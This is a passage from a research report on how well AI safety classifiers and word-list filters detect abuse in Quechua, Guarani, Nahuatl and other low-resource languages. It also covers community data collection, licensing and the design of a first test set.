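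Qwen3Guard's scores in smaller languages also depend heavily on whether its third label, "controversial", counts as safe or unsafe. The label is for messages that some policies would allow. RTP-LX is a collection of prompts that people adapted and annotated in each language. When "controversial" counts as unsafe, the largest version's F1 on RTP-LX is 0.889 in Spanish and averages 0.839 across the 30 languages that Zhao and colleagues do not report separately. When it counts as safe, the Spanish score falls to 0.774 and the average to 0.439. A company that blocks only messages labeled "unsafe" would probably miss most of the harmful prompts in those 30 languages.

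### Lists of toxic words

Word lists are an older and simpler way to cover many languages. The lists that Meta released with *No Language Left Behind* cover 200 languages, including Guarani, Ayacucho Quechua and Central Aymara, but not Nahuatl or any Mayan language. The average list has 271 entries, and half of the lists have 143 or fewer. Human translators produced the lists using a template with space for different forms of a word.

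ETOX, Meta's program for applying the lists, counts a word only if it stands alone between spaces or punctuation marks, according to *Nollywood* (2024), a study that used it on films. Under that rule, an entry such as *wasi* ("house") would miss *wasiykunapi* and the noun's other forms, which would almost fill a list of typical length. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) notes that the lists often include several forms of one word but miss forms of another.

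Searching for an entry inside longer words would catch more forms but also match unrelated words. A search for the Guarani *mano* ("die") would find *omano* ("he dies"), but also the Spanish *hermano* ("brother") and *humano* ("human"), which could easily appear in a Jopara comment.

Many of the lists' matches are wrong even in English. Costa-jussà and colleagues found matches for 110 English entries in their speech clips, and for 51 of these entries, at least 60% of the matches were harmless. Matches for mild insults such as "stupid" and "fool" were most often wrong. Matches for slurs were usually correct but accounted for little of the toxic speech. The researchers did this check only for English and Spanish.

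The lists would also miss insults that depend on a whole phrase, such as the Quechua one about a dog's mouth. But word lists have one advantage over a neural network, because a Quechua speaker can open the file, see what is wrong and correct it.

### Five systems in eleven languages

The most careful independent test of such filters covers only two of the languages in this report, Spanish and English, but its results still matter for the others. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) tested a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier built on XLM-R, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard in eleven languages: Arabic, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. None is low-resource, though the Hindi sentences were in Latin letters, as is common online.

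Native-speaking experts wrote or checked the test sentences. About 140 per language were hateful but contained no slurs, swear words or open insults. Around 900 were harmless but resembled hate, for example because they quoted a hateful remark to object to it. The guard models processed a sample of at least 418 of these harmless sentences.

For each system, Sabadin and colleagues calculated how often a hateful sentence got a higher score than a harmless one. This measure, called AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They compared each system's AUC with how accurately individual native speakers had sorted the same sentences. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did clearly worse than the speakers, by 6 to 55 percentage points. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth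 was PolyGuard in Dutch.

The table gives the shares of hateful and harmless sentences that the two larger guard models flagged in four of the languages. The shares for hateful sentences are calculated from the published rates of missed hate.

| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless | PolyGuard: hateful | PolyGuard: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91% | 26% | 99% | 61% |
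| Spanish | 91% | 31% | 96% | 64% |
| Arabic | 37% | 29% | 84% | 69% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 23% | 20% | 60% | 57% |

In Hindi, both models flagged hateful sentences barely more often than harmless ones. Native speakers classified the same sentences with an accuracy of 0.92. PolyGuard's training languages include both Arabic and Hindi, but its Hindi data was probably in the standard Devanagari script. If so, the label "Hindi" referred to a way of writing that many users avoid online. A filter trained on formal Guarani could fail on Jopara for the same reason.

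A larger model did not solve this problem in Arabic or Hindi. The large Qwen3Guard had an AUC of 0.59 in Arabic, compared with 0.55 for the small one, and both scored 0.54 in Hindi. In the nine other languages, the average AUC rose from 0.65 with the small model to 0.81 with the large one.

The test was harsh because developers built the guard models to check requests to chat models, not to moderate hate speech, and because the harmless sentences were deliberately tricky. In another respect it may have been too easy, since the English sentences have been public since 2021 and the systems could have learned from them.

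### A shared cause for opposite errors

Sabadin and colleagues argue that over-removal and under-protection both happen because a system classifies a message by its wording instead of by what the writer is doing with it. Such a system flags a slur that members of a group use affectionately among themselves, and allows a polite message that asks a child to keep a conversation secret. Researchers usually treat over-removal as a problem of fairness and under-protection as one of missing data. If the cause is the same, adjusting the threshold only reduces one error by increasing the other.

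The word list fits this argument best. It flagged 53% of the harmless sentences in English. In Arabic, where few of its entries matched, it flagged only 4% of them but missed all of the hate. Whether the list wrongly flagged harmless sentences or missed hate depended largely on how much of the language it covered. PolyGuard fits in a different way, because it wrongly flagged more in Arabic than in any other language and also missed more hate there than in any language except Hindi.

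However, poor comprehension could produce the same errors. A model that does not understand romanised Hindi cannot judge what a writer is doing, however its developers define harm. Sabadin and colleagues accept that a filter based on behaviour would still need data in each language. They did not test such a filter. They also have a commercial interest in the idea, since two of them co-founded Tuteliq, which develops such systems, and the third advises the company.

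For Quechua, poor comprehension is probably the larger problem now, because the encoders have learned so little of the language. The argument about wording matters more once a model handles the language well. Even in English, their strongest language, none of these systems matched native speakers.

The Hindi results also show why a low rate of wrong flags can mislead. All three guard models flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, so Hindi speakers would seem the best treated if wrong flags were the only measure. Quechua speakers could seem equally well treated by a filter that hardly reacts to Quechua.

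### Whether an untested filter is better than none

The main argument for cross-lingual transfer is that it saves money and time. Training CREST required one English dataset, a translation program and a single graphics card. Bansal and Mishra report that it runs more than ten times faster than large guard models, and they intend it for devices such as phones. People are already receiving threats, and labelling abuse in every Indigenous language would take years.

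The best evidence for transfer comes from OmniTOX, because people labelled its test clips in each language. When Alastruey and colleagues trained a version on only English and Spanish, its average AUC over 30 languages was 0.82, compared with 0.86 for the version trained on all 30. Most of the ability to recognise toxic speech therefore transferred, but the weakest language scored only 0.62. They also caution that the encoder may poorly represent languages with little training text, and that the many English and Spanish examples may favour Western ideas of what is toxic.

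Another cheap option is to translate each message into English and use an English filter. Dan and colleagues find that this can be competitive because English filters are the most developed, but that translation errors are a particular problem in text that mixes languages and in languages with complex words. Jopara and Quechua are therefore hard for this method too.

Whether a weak filter is better than none depends on how weak it is and what the platform does with the messages it flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comments are hateful. At the large Qwen3Guard's Spanish rates, it would flag 91 hateful comments and about 3,020 harmless ones. A moderator who read the same number of comments at random would find 31 hateful ones, about a third as many. At its romanised Hindi rates, it would flag 23 hateful comments and about 1,970 harmless ones, while random reading would find 20 hateful ones. A real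 comment section would contain fewer tricky harmless sentences, so the filter would make fewer wrong flags in both languages than these figures suggest. But a filter that performed as badly in Quechua as this one did in romanised Hindi would save a moderator almost no work, and it would silence many people if the platform deleted whatever it flagged.

A filter that falsely claims to cover a language can also do harm even if it removes no posts. A platform that buys a filter for "100 languages" may assume that Quechua is one of them, conclude from the small number of flags that there is little abuse, and see no reason to hire Quechua-speaking moderators. Without a filter, the gap would at least be obvious. Sabadin and colleagues advise platforms not to treat a lack of flags in a poorly supported language as evidence that there was no harm, and to send doubtful cases to people who speak the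 language.

Transfer is a reasonable way to build a first filter, but a poor basis for automatic removal in a language where nobody has measured the errors. Measuring them would cost far less than training a new filter. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 cases per language would distinguish a 20% error rate from a 10% one four times out of five, and about 800 would distinguish 15% from 10%. For Quechua, the smaller test would require 200 hateful and 200 harmless comments for each main branch of the family, written or checked by speakers of that branch. Until developers have such results, their filters should return "unsupported language" for a Quechua message instead of "safe".

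## Data gathered by speakers and their communities

Speakers of Quechua, Nahuatl and other Indigenous languages of the Americas collect data for language technology, usually with university researchers. Nearly all of it is general language data, such as recordings, translations and everyday sentences. Apart from the Jopara tweets of 2023, there is hardly any data about harm, such as labelled abuse or harmful requests written by speakers.

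### Recording Quechua for Common Voice

Volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice contribute sentences, read them aloud and check each other's recordings. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (Huaman, Huaman and colleagues, 2025) reports 191.1 hours of speech from 238 people across the platform's 17 Quechua varieties. The hours are spread very unevenly. Southern Pastaza Quechua had 16 hours, and the Quichua of highland Chimborazo, in Ecuador, had none.

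Puno Quechua, which about 465,000 people speak in southern Peru, had 12 hours of recorded speech from 14 people. A campaign in January and February 2026 helped raise that to 66 hours. *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in Britain, the United States and France worked with the National University of the Altiplano in Puno and a local community group, Illariy Ch'aska. Participants read sentences aloud and answered questions in their own words on subjects such as farming, health care and technology. Of the 396 people who registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the whole campaign. The volunteers received certificates and vouchers. Anyone may use the recordings for any purpose.

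Transcription held the project back more than recording did. Schools in Puno teach almost entirely in Spanish, so few speakers have learned to write Quechua. When speakers read a text aloud, a volunteer only needs to confirm that the recording matches it. Free answers have to be transcribed from scratch, and people had transcribed and checked only 14.7% of them. The researchers used an existing speech recognition model to transcribe another 30 hours and trained on its imperfect output.

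They measured the results by word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

| System | Read sentences | Free answers | Radio and social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's omniASR (largest version), used as it was | 26.6% | 11.1% | 23.7% |
| XLS-R, trained on the checked recordings | 2.1% | 13.6% | 35.5% |
| XLS-R, also trained on untranscribed audio and machine transcripts | 2.1% | 3.2% | 27.4% |

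A fairly small model trained on the speakers' recordings got about one word in fifty wrong in read speech, while Meta's much larger model got about one in four wrong. The two were tested on different samples, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. The small model did worse than Meta's on speech from radio and social media, however. That sample is only 16 minutes long, but it is the closest of the three to what a moderation system would have to transcribe.

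The choice of topics may be part of the reason. In the earlier phase, the Puno team favoured subjects such as farming and daily life partly to keep Spanish out of the recordings. This produces cleaner Quechua, but a model trained on it has few examples of the mixed speech that bilingual people use online.

### Mexican groups and AmericasNLP

Comunidad Elotl develops language technology for Mexico's Indigenous languages. Its *Py-Elotl* software gives access to Spanish texts paired with Nahuatl, Otomí and Mixtec, and its free program Esquite lets others build such collections. Collections built by communities may not reflect everyday language. Gutierrez-Vasques, Sierra and Hernandez Pompa report in *Axolotl* that most sources of the Nahuatl collection were printed books from different regions and periods, and that digitising them introduced errors.

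Other researchers have built on this work. *AmericasNLI* (2021) lists Comunidad Elotl's website as its only source of paired Otomí and Spanish sentences, 4,889 in all. It has 26,032 pairs for Guarani, 16,145 for Nahuatl and 125,008 for Ayacucho Quechua, which has the most because its pairs come from a collection of Jehovah's Witnesses texts. The same numbers appear in *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning* (2022), which used data from a 2021 translation competition.

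AmericasNLP, which ran that competition, is a network of researchers that holds a yearly workshop. *Neural Machine Translation for the Indigenous Languages of the Americas* (2023) describes it as one of the community-driven groups that have begun to create their own data. For its 2026 competition, AmericasNLP published a new set of images of Indigenous cultures, captioned in Guarani, Yucatec Maya, Central Veracruz Nahuatl, Bribri and Wixárika. *Findings of the AmericasNLP 2026 Shared Task on Cultural Image Captioning* (Bui, Guzmán and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight teams entered and that the best systems wrote captions that were understandable but showed too little detail and cultural knowledge.

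The paper's 34 authors are the 16 organisers named in AmericasNLP's call for participants (*CFP*) and 18 other people. Many of the 18 presumably helped to make the captions. If so, they received the same formal credit as the academics, which is more than most annotators get.

The teams had only 50 development examples per language. *Retrieval-Augmented Long-Context Translation for Cultural Image Captioning* (Dhawan, Driggers-Ellis and colleagues, 2026) describes one entry, which generated each caption in Spanish and then translated it into the Indigenous language. Anything the Spanish caption leaves out is lost, much as an insult can be lost when a platform reviews Quechua posts in translation.

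Quechua activists have addressed safety more directly, though as advocates. Global Voices' *LIVE on August 14* (2025) announced a public discussion of content moderation in Quechua, with Thakur and the Quechua linguist and illustrator Nicaela León Coico among the speakers. The event produced no dataset. Global Voices also runs Rising Voices, a programme that supports Indigenous-language activists online. Networks like these could recruit annotators and help decide what counts as abuse.

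### Why data about harm is scarcer

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 AI experts about detecting harmful content. Six worked on Tamil, six on Swahili, five on Maghrebi Arabic and three on Quechua, and two worked for vendors that cover several Indian languages. The Quechua experts were a linguist and a doctoral student in Europe, and a lecturer in Peru. None of the three worked for a platform, so the study's accounts from inside the companies concern other languages.

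Academics complained most about access to posts. X and Reddit had restricted it, and Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts. TikTok offered its official research access only in the United States and Europe, so the lecturer in Peru could not have applied. Some researchers copied posts by hand or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, which took a long time and produced datasets that were often too small for training. Thakur did collect thousands of public comments, but he works for an organisation in Washington.

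The Quechua experts said companies relied instead on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era texts. When the linguist's group contacted Google, the company proposed that they volunteer. The linguist feared Google would appropriate their free labour. The lecturer also depended on volunteers and felt unable to rush people who were helping out of generosity. Labelling a dataset therefore took months, and the team often labelled only part of it.

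Researchers who are short of money often run an existing toxicity program first and have people label only the comments it flags. This saves work, but annotators never see the toxic comments that the program misses. A Swahili researcher gave the example of "dawg", which is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya.

Many of the experts also blamed tools designed around English. The Quechua linguist complained that language models split words such as *rimanqakuma* ("they will definitely speak") in the wrong places. The linguist said that splitting them into meaningful parts had significantly improved results for Quechua, but the study gives no figures.

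Shahid and colleagues conclude that more data would not be enough without better tools and a fairer distribution of money and power. The experts' accounts of unpaid work and lack of access support the point about money. It is harder to judge from interviews whether better tools are needed. The Puno project suggests that standard tools can improve a great deal with the right data, at least in speech recognition.

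### Two African comparisons

Two projects in Africa have gone further than anything in the Americas, and they involved speakers in different ways. *AfriGuard* covers ten African languages. The chat model Grok 3 generated about 500 scenarios for each language, set in the country where people speak it, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each scenario. One Swahili pair contains a harmless request for how to register a charity in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a harmful request for a fraudulent email that pretends to come from the UN refugee agency there. Google's translation program translated the English text into the African languages. Three native speakers for each language then judged the scenarios, corrected the translations and labelled the requests.

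The work took 30 annotators, ten coordinators, three senior reviewers and two assistants. They signed contracts and earned more than the average daily wage in their countries. The annotators received training, breaks, extra time and access to support, and the paper thanks them by name. It does not give the total cost or hours.

Training Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on the data raised its average F1 for sorting safe from unsafe requests in the African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. A new program for recognising refusals scored over 90%, while an existing one that did not cover these languages scored under 70%.

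These gains are probably larger than a platform would see. Grok wrote both the training and test requests, so a model could benefit from learning Grok's style. The training data also included many examples that no speaker had checked, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the speakers' work.

All three annotators agreed on 98.8% of the safe and unsafe labels. That is very high, but groups with low agreement had reviewed their labels, and a request for a fraudulent email is easy to classify. Annotators of the Jopara tweets, which were real posts, agreed less often.

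*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from human-written questions that Google had collected from 155 experts in six African countries, including health workers, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a chat assistant, and two other models wrote conversations in which the assistant either followed the rules or broke them. A guard model has to identify the conversations in which the assistant broke the rules.

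Most of the 15 models tested did much worse once the rules and conversations were in African languages.

| Model (F1) | All in English | All in an African language |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97% | 78% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 64% | 42% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58% | 61% |

A company that looked only at the English results would badly overestimate how well DeepSeek-3.1 protects speakers of these languages. But some of the drop may come from faulty translations. Google Translate was used to translate the experts' English questions into the African languages, and only four volunteers checked the translations, with 20 examples each in four languages. The rest were filtered by an automatic quality score, which excluded 290 of the 388 Igbo test items and none of the 435 in Swahili.

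A Quechua or Guarani test made this way would probably lose many items too, especially in the varieties that translation programs handle worst. Both African projects used speakers mainly to check or inspire machine-written text. A few hundred items would be enough for a first test in an Indigenous American language, so it makes more sense to have speakers write the requests themselves.

### Who controls the data

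Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that Indigenous peoples should govern data about their communities, lands and languages. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, set out four principles for this in 2019, known as CARE. For a collection of abusive comments, they would mean roughly the following:

- Collective benefit: the speakers gain something from the data, such as better moderation.
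- Authority to control: they decide who may use it and for what.
- Responsibility: those who use it explain to the speakers how their work supports them.
- Ethics: the speakers' rights and wellbeing come first at every stage, including later uses that nobody planned.

The Sovereign Bodies Institute, a Native-led organisation in North America, gathers records of missing and murdered Indigenous people. According to *Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026), it invites Indigenous-led advocacy and investigative groups to request access by email and explain what they need and why. The study quotes a call for "Indigenous data keepers that hold that data, because it's sacred to us".

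Language projects mostly rely on licences, which vary widely even for one language. Mozilla Data Collective, a site where groups publish datasets on their own terms, offers several Nahuatl collections.

| Collection | Licence | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Western Sierra Puebla recordings (Common Voice) | CC0 | No identifying speakers, no re-sharing |
| Highland Puebla expressions (Kaltepetlahtol) | CC BY-SA | Credit, and the same licence for adapted versions |
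| Tetelancingo recordings (Kaltepetlahtol) | CC BY-NC | Credit, no commercial use, no imitating speakers' voices |
| Zacatlán and Tepetzintla transcriptions | CC BY-ND | Credit, no sharing of altered versions |

The Tetelancingo terms come closest to CARE. They name Kaltepetlahtol, a Mexican civil association, as steward, and their ban on voice cloning protects speakers from a use that many of them may never have considered. The association has ties to academia. Pugh, Wing and colleagues describe the collection in *Ihquin tlahtouah in Tetelahtzincocah*, and four of the five authors belong to Kaltepetlahtol, two of them also to Indiana University. The licence gives the steward a say over commercial use but does not by itself return any money to the speakers.

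In *Zacatlán Tepetzintla Nahuatl Audio*, Amith, Domínguez Alcántara and colleagues (2026) say they chose the licence for their recordings to ensure ethical use and recognition of the native speakers. An earlier version had already appeared on another site (OpenSLR, *Tepetzintla Zacatlan Nahuatl Endangered Language*), and new licence terms cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

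Common Voice releases its data under CC0, which gives up nearly all the rights a licence would normally reserve, but it also bans re-sharing. The ban may bind people who accept the site's terms, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who received a copy from them.

### The case for open data, and its limits

Open data has advantages for small languages. A student in Puno can use the Quechua recordings without money or legal help, and other researchers can check published results. A local organisation could run the Puno team's best model on an ordinary computer, because it needs about 2 gigabytes of memory, compared with 30 for Meta's largest model.

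But companies can use CC0 data too, without paying or crediting anyone, and speakers cannot later withdraw permission. In 2025, Huaman and colleagues called for ensuring that communities understand this and for exploring community licences or benefit-sharing agreements. The 2026 campaign nevertheless used CC0, which Common Voice applies to everything it collects.

Under a non-commercial licence, a platform could not use the Tetelancingo data to build a commercial language identifier without the steward's permission, although Nahuatl speakers might benefit from one. The restriction gives the association something to negotiate with, which the Quechua linguist lacked when Google suggested volunteering. But a small association may struggle to find out whether a company has ignored the licence terms.

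Publishing general recordings openly is defensible if the speakers have understood what they are giving up. Publishing abusive comments is much harder to defend, because they contain personal information about the women they target, and the people who wrote them never agreed to appear in a dataset. Publishing a test also makes it less useful, because developers may train on it, deliberately or not.

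### Detection and surveillance

A program that finds threats in Quechua can also help the authorities find protesters. Shahid and colleagues describe hashtags that mix Swahili and English, which current tools split badly. They discuss these hashtags because people use them to incite attacks while evading detection. Their example, though, is *#TupataneTuesday*, roughly "let's meet on Tuesday", which protesters used. Software that analyses it correctly helps both moderators looking for incitement and police looking for a demonstration.

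The worry is serious in the Andes, where some people write political posts in Quechua because they expect less moderation than in Spanish. Speech recognition could be even more useful to the authorities than a text classifier, since it makes hours of community radio or voice messages searchable.

Withholding data offers only partial protection, because large chat models already understand some Quechua and Guarani, and Meta's speech model covers Puno Quechua. Refusing to build a safety test would not remove those abilities, and it would leave users without evidence of how well platforms protect them.

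The risk also depends on what a project releases. A few hundred labelled comments are enough to measure a filter's errors but too few to train a model well, whereas anyone could download a trained classifier and run it on other people's messages. It would be sensible to start with a test set and decide later whether to release a classifier. The labels should cover insults, threats and harassment but not "political" or "anti-government" content, because labelling such content would make the data more useful for censorship than for protection.

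### What a first safety set would need

A first test set for Quechua or Guarani should have two parts, because moderation and refusal are different tasks. One part would contain 200 abusive and 200 harmless comments per variety, the numbers Sabadin and colleagues calculated. The other would contain pairs of requests to a chat model, as in *AfriGuard*, with one harmful and one harmless request on the same subject. The harmless requests would show whether a model refuses everything it does not understand.

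| | Quechua | Guarani |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties | Central Quechua, Southern Quechua and Kichwa, scored separately | Paraguayan Guarani first, then others such as that of Corrientes |
| Mixed text | Spanish insults with Quechua endings, and switches within a comment | Guarani, light Jopara and heavy Jopara, with plenty of mixed words |
| Harmless look-alikes | *Simi* meaning "language", and fans asking where a singer will perform | *Mano* meaning "hand", and promises not to hurt someone |
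| Spelling | Three and five vowels, and words written by ear | With and without tildes on nasal vowels |

Half of the harmless comments could be comments that resemble harmful ones, and the other half could be a random sample, with results reported separately for each. The first half would show whether a filter reacts to single words, and the random sample would show how often it would wrongly flag ordinary users' comments.

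At least three people should label each comment, and the dataset should keep all their answers. If two men consider a remark about a woman's eyes a compliment, but a woman who receives such remarks every day considers it harassment, a majority vote would record only "harmless". Tamil researchers in the interview study worked with survivors of harassment for this reason. The survivors recognised comments such as "you are my sweetheart" as part of a pattern that other annotators would probably have missed.

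The labelling is manageable. If one comment in ten is abusive, a first reader needs roughly 17 hours, at 30 seconds per comment, to read about 2,000 comments and find 200 abusive ones. Three annotators who each spend a minute on each of the 400 selected comments need another 20 hours in total. Recruitment, training, discussion and breaks could easily double the total, but even 80 paid hours per variety is a small expense for a platform. Getting access to the comments may be harder than paying to label them.

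Annotators should know before they start that they will read abuse, and they should be able to skip items or stop without losing pay. They also need short sessions and someone to talk to, ideally in their own language. Several of the researchers whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed had used students to label hate speech and could not offer them mental health support. *AfriGuard* reduced exposure by having a model write the requests. This is a reasonable compromise for refusal tests but a poor one for comments, because a model is unlikely to reproduce the insults people use in Ancash. Annotators should also decide whether the dataset credits them by name, since some may fear retaliation.

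The steward could keep the test private, run companies' filters on it and publish the scores for each variety. Researchers could apply for access, as they do at the Sovereign Bodies Institute. A few invented examples would show the public what kind of material the test contains.

The choice of steward is less clear. Nobody represents all Quechua people in Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador, so each variety would probably need its own organisation, as Puno had for its recordings. Local control can also silence people within a community. Some of the hostility Thakur documented came from other Quechua people. An organisation run by people who share those attitudes might not label such comments as abuse, so women who have received them should have a vote on the labelling rules and the release of the data.
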